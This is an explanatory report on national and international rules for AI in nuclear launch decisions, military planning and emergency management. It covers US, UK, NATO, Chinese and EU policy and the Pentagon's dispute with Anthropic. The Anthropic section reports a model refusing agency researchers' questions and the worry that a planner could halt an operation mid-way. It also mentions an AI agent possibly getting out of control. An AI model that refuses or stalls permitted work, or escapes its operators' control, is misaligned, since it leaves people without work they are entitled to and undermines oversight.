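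"Control" could mean at least three things: that a person must approve the launch at the time, that a person can stop it, or that a person approved the conditions for it beforehand. Only the first clearly rules out a Dead Hand. The American proposal for one relies on the third, which would let a country switch on automatic retaliation and still claim that a human controlled the decision. None of the pledges explicitly settles whether advance approval is enough, though the American law's requirement of positive human action comes closest to doing so.

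The pledges also cover only nuclear weapons. A drone or missile that chooses its own targets could hit a radar, bunker or airfield that the other side needs for its nuclear forces, and the other side might treat the attack as the start of a nuclear war. Kimball says that India launched an attack of this kind during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. He gives no details, and an Indian air marshal publicly denied hitting a suspected nuclear site, so the example is doubtful. Even if it is wrong, both sides could keep every promise about nuclear decisions and still cause such a crisis with conventional weapons.

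Finally, nobody can verify the pledges, because inspectors would need to see secret code, as Lin pointed out. Participants in the Federation's workshop feared that states would suspect a rival of connecting its warning sensors directly to its missiles, and a pledge can't disprove that suspicion. The resolution asks only for published policies and voluntary reports, and other governments could check little of what these contain.

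### Why an unverifiable promise can still help

A promise can change behaviour without proof if governments are already fairly close to trusting each other. Suppose a government would rate the outcome 10 if both sides kept people in charge, 0 if only it did, and, for simplicity, 6 if it automated, whatever its rival did. If it gives a probability *p* that its rival will keep people in charge, then keeping people in charge itself has an expected value of 10*p*, which is more than 6 when *p* is above 60 per cent.

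A pledge that raised *p* from 55 to 65 per cent would therefore persuade this government not to automate, but one that raised it from 20 to 30 per cent would not change its decision. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same pledge could be useful between Washington and Paris, or perhaps Washington and Beijing, and useless between two governments that expect each other to lie. The pledge also has to be somewhat believable, because a rival that would gain a military advantage from the other side's restraint has a reason to promise restraint and then automate.

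A state that wanted to frighten its enemies with automatic retaliation would have little reason to keep the system secret, since a secret threat can't deter anyone. That makes some kinds of cheating less attractive, but it doesn't reliably prevent them. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, which makes more sense if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders than to scare American ones.

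Promises can also matter at home. An officer who receives a proposal for automatic launch can object that it contradicts stated national policy, which is safer for her career than saying she personally dislikes it. In the United States, members of Congress can ask the Pentagon how a new warning system complies with the 2025 act. This works best in countries where officials can object and legislators get answers, and would probably do very little in North Korea.

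The votes on resolution 80/23 are some evidence that non-binding statements have an effect. Otherwise, six nuclear-armed states would have had little reason to oppose the resolution, and Mexico would have been unlikely to provoke a joint reply from three of them. The resolution's supporters can now also ask each nuclear-armed state to explain what it means by control, every year if necessary. RSIS considers this continuing discussion the resolution's main achievement.

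The pledges do harm if governments or the public overestimate what they cover. Ben Green's criticism of human oversight applies here too, because a promise that a person will decide can make it easier to approve AI in warning and planning, where most of the danger may lie. A leader could truthfully tell voters that no machine will ever launch a missile while the military installed models that few people could check.

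Governments could make their promises more exact without revealing much. They could say whether approval given in advance counts as control, and list the functions from which they exclude AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends putting the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority, off limits to AI and turning human control into technical requirements and training. Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, and independent audits. Audits would be the hardest to arrange, because few governments would give an auditor independent enough to convince a rival access to their launch systems.

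Kimball also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Leaders would then have more time to check a warning, which would reduce the danger from AI without anyone having to define AI. Other countries could verify some versions of this change, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. But governments would have to weigh the extra time against the risk, raised by Chambers and colleagues, of a race to put the weapons back on alert in a crisis.

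## What rules do governments set for AI in other military and emergency decisions?

Outside nuclear command, no major government appears to have published a law on how much of its crisis planning an AI may do. Military rules mostly concern weapons that choose their own targets, and many are internal policies that a defence ministry can change by itself. The European Union has stricter rules for AI in power grids and emergency calls, but they exempt military and national security uses. A government could therefore face more checks on an armed drone than on an AI planner that recommends sending troops.

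### American rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main rule on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that the people who command and operate them be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, according to Military Times.

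Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development starts and again before troops receive them. Weapons that intercept incoming missiles under an operator's supervision are exempt, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to react. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

The word "appropriate" has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American diplomats told other governments in 2018 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons and situations. They also said that human judgement doesn't require manual control. An officer might choose the area and the hour in which a missile searches for enemy radars without approving each radar. The vague wording is reasonable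 for engineers working on very different weapons, but it makes the rule hard to break.

The directive generally doesn't cover an AI planner, because a planner isn't a weapon. It does apply to software that picks out or ranks targets as part of a weapon, but it has no requirements for a program that writes a campaign plan, calls up reservists or estimates whether a neighbour is about to attack.

American officers have to follow the directive, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law only requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

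### The "AI-first" strategy

The Pentagon's newest policy encourages delegation to AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. Military Times describes this as redesigning the military's work around what AI can currently do. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for decision support and battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, which includes nearly everything an AI planner would do in a war.

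The strategy is binding on Pentagon officials, but it mainly covers what they must build and buy. It doesn't limit how much decision-making they can delegate to AI. It also requires them to make new models available within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat the tests a crisis planner would need after every update.

Under the strategy, new contracts with AI suppliers must permit "any lawful use". This term limits use only as far as the law does, and no American statute specifically restricts the use of AI to draft war plans. The same issue led to a public fight between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers.

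### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account based on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

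On 3 March, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws. The courts have so far disagreed about them:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
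| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the difference in wording. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the San Francisco court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in its own case and attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

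The appeals court's reasoning matters most for an AI planner. The Pentagon said people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable and held that the law didn't require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

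This evidence is fairly thin. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. But the underlying worry is sensible, because people could die if a planner stopped halfway through an evacuation when a word in its orders triggered a refusal.

The opposite worry is also reasonable, because a planner that never refused an order would make an executive coup easier. Neither court had to decide which kinds of requests a military model should refuse.

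The two restrictions would have done little to limit planning, because a model that drafts an operation for a general to approve is not an autonomous weapon and is usually not a surveillance tool. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the company's terms as much broader in a television interview in November. He said they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a minor site. If he was right, the contract would have restricted military planning more directly than any American law does. But he was describing an opponent's terms, and the accounts of the failed negotiations mention only two points of dispute.

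A supplier's terms are a weak way to govern a crisis planner. The government can switch to a supplier with looser terms, the supplier can change its terms, and voters have no say in either decision. The terms may also be slow to have any effect. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

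### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could replace some of these internal policies with law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and say more about what the phrase requires. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems it covers would have to:

- let human operators supervise them;
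- include a way to intervene or shut them down;
- fail safely, so that people can take manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- record the data and logic behind the choice of targets;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, other international law and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the database covered intelligence software, it would presumably include the false report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship. The section applies to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but several of its requirements make most sense for systems that attack something. It isn't clear how they would apply to a program that plans fuel deliveries.

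The bill would flatly prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. So even the strictest part of the draft covers the final decision but not the plans a president would choose from.

Two other features weaken it. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies. It also gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds, and an overstretched office could easily approve whatever contractors send it.

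None of this was law by early December. *Defense Readout* (2026), a mid-November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its version by 216 to 212 in July. The Senate's version failed a procedural vote that month, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal that the Senate's AI rules largely follow, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the rules may well return even if this bill fails. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to include such limits.

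The Pentagon is reorganizing around autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September memorandum in which Hegseth plans a new command for them by October 2027. The Senate bill would authorize a similar command, but by early December the Republican head of the House committee had signalled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. A new command would change who trains and buys for these forces, but wouldn't by itself change what AI may decide.

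### Britain, NATO and China

British military rules cover planning software more clearly than American ones. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all AI in the ministry, from weapons to office tools, at every stage from research to retirement. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, collect evidence that the system is dependable, and refer the riskiest projects to more senior people.

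A British AI crisis planner would therefore need a named person in charge and a record of its testing, even if it only gave advice. But JSP 936 doesn't limit how much can be delegated to AI. For weapons, British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase. JSP 936 is an internal rulebook that staff must follow, but the ministry can revise it without asking Parliament and might not publish the assessments.

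NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Governability, the most useful of these for an AI planner, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. A commander could meet this principle by providing an off switch, even if nobody had time to use it. The principles cover planning software as well as weapons, so they should apply to NATO's copy of Maven. But they are political commitments, and no court or inspector enforces them.

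China has said since at least 2021 that weapons should remain under human control and that people must bear the final responsibility for them. In a paper to the UN weapons talks that year, it urged all countries, particularly the major powers, to be cautious about military AI. These are diplomatic positions, and the Chinese military hasn't published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09.

China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is also extremely narrow. In a 2018 paper, it listed five basic characteristics:

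1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No person intervenes at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It attacks regardless of conditions, targets or circumstances.
5. It learns by itself and can develop beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet China's definition, adding a working off switch would exempt almost any weapon. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so China can support a ban without giving up much. Its definition wouldn't affect an AI planner.

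### AI in civil emergencies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed binding law on AI in civil emergencies. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. If an AI planner both moved troops and sent out ambulances, its use would not be exclusively military, and the Act would still apply to its ambulance work.

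The Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that sorts emergency calls, decides the order in which police, firefighters and ambulances go out, or ranks patients for emergency care. High-risk uses also include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating.

The Act allows high-risk systems, but the supplier has to test and document them, and the systems must keep logs. People must be able to oversee a system while it is running, ignore its output and stop it. The Act also names automation bias as a danger that overseers should understand. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a system that acts unless stopped could comply if the people watching it were competent and had time to step in.

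The Act also partly covers advice from AI. A use on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it does only a minor task and doesn't materially influence a decision. Suggesting which caller should get the first ambulance clearly influences a decision. This goes further than most military rules, which barely address recommendations as long as a person makes the final choice.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the main duties to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028. Some bans already apply. For example, the police can't use AI to predict from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, so a planner couldn't lawfully list likely looters this way during a blackout.

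If lives are in imminent danger, police or civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk system before the usual compliance checks. They must request permission during the emergency or soon afterwards, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results. Discarding a ranking of emergency calls, however, does not undo ambulance trips already made because of it.

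The United States has no equivalent statute for federal emergency management, but an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office binds civilian agencies such as FEMA. It classes AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI that controls safety-critical functions of emergency services or power grids is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems, assess their effects, train their operators and keep human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements if they would seriously obstruct critical work, which a disaster agency could probably claim in any real crisis. The memorandum excludes national security systems.

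Britain has no specific law on AI in crisis management either. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) advises officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but it is only guidance. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a stronger constraint. Under the Act, the monarch or a senior minister makes emergency regulations and must declare that they are necessary and proportionate. Software can't make that declaration, but a minister could make it after reading only a summary the software wrote. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament must approve them within a week of receiving them.

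### What states have agreed together

The US government launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is one of the few international texts that clearly include decision-support systems. Endorsing states say they will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to recognize automation bias, and make it possible to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text left this out. The declaration isn't binding, and endorsing states don't have to report what they have changed.

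The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the great powers has fallen with each summit.

| Summit | Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Declined | Declined |

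Reuters reported in February 2026 that only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the text, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. These requests are mild, and most are close to what the Pentagon's weapons rules already require. The United States therefore probably refused to sign more because it dislikes international rules on AI than because it objected to these ones, although signing could also have led to questions about planning software.

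The UN General Assembly has attracted broader support because it votes by majority and its resolutions aren't binding. Resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, passed in December 2024 and affirmed that international law applies to AI throughout a system's life. Klare reports that a follow-up passed in committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against it. The follow-up urged governments to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and arranged a three-day exchange of views in 2026. Its subject is broad enough that it could include crisis planners, but it sets no rule for them.

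Talks on a binding treaty cover only autonomous weapons, and they made little progress in November 2026. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

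Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can block them. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia drew out the talks and the United States didn't support binding rules, according to *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted it fell short of what the secretary-general had wanted.

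Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as earlier governments did to ban landmines and cluster bombs. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how many countries might at least be interested. But if the United States and Russia didn't join, the treaty wouldn't bind two of the leading builders of these weapons. Even a successful treaty probably wouldn't cover AI planners, because it would regulate how a machine attacks a target, not how a government decides to order the attack.

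The United States and China took a different approach in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement, the Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

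An incident channel could prevent a disaster, although it doesn't limit what either side may delegate to AI. One government could use it to ask whether the other had ordered an attack on its network or whether an AI agent had got out of control. The answer would help only if the other side knew what its own systems had done and was willing to admit it. Developers don't always know in time what their systems have done, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

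### Which rules would apply in the blackout?

Suppose the country in the three-day blackout had combined the stricter rules from several places: the EU's AI Act with all its duties in force, British law on emergency powers and reservists, and the American directive on weapons. The same planner would then face very different rules depending on the task.

| Task | Inform, recommend or draft the plan | Act unless stopped | Act alone |
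|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the grid | Permitted, with safeguards if the task is high-risk | Permitted if engineers can intervene in time | Forbidden if the task is high-risk and nobody can intervene |
| Send out ambulances | Permitted, with testing and oversight | Permitted if staff can intervene in time | Forbidden if nobody can intervene |
| Impose a curfew | Mostly unaddressed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
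| Call up reservists | Mostly unaddressed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Attack targets at the border with armed drones | Mostly unaddressed, unless the software is part of the weapon | Permitted, usually after senior review | Permitted after senior review |

Laws that aren't about AI bar the planner from ordering the curfew or the call-up. In Britain, for example, the Reserve Forces Act 1996 requires an order from the monarch or the defence secretary to call out reserves. Under "act unless stopped", the planner would send the order if nobody objected for ten minutes, but a failure to object doesn't count as an order from either of them.

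A minister might try to get around this by signing an order in advance that would take effect if the planner put the chance of an attack above 80 per cent. Governments do make conditional orders, so a court might not reject this one automatically. But it would probably ask whether the minister had judged the call-up necessary or had left that judgement to the software. None of the AI rules addresses this question.

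The drones' designers would have to show that people could exercise judgement over the use of force, and senior officials would normally review the weapon twice. But the directive would not require anyone to review the planner's report that the neighbour was invading, or its draft order to deploy the drones. If the report were wrong, the army could follow every rule on the weapon and still send the drones to a border where no attack was coming.

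"Draft the plan" is therefore the highest level open to the planner for almost everything. The cabinet could lawfully sign all eighty steps in an hour, as long as each was within its powers. If the planner belonged to the defence ministry, a rulebook like JSP 936 would at least require it to be tested. A civilian planner that worked only on national security would fall outside the AI Act, and the country might have no other rule requiring testing.
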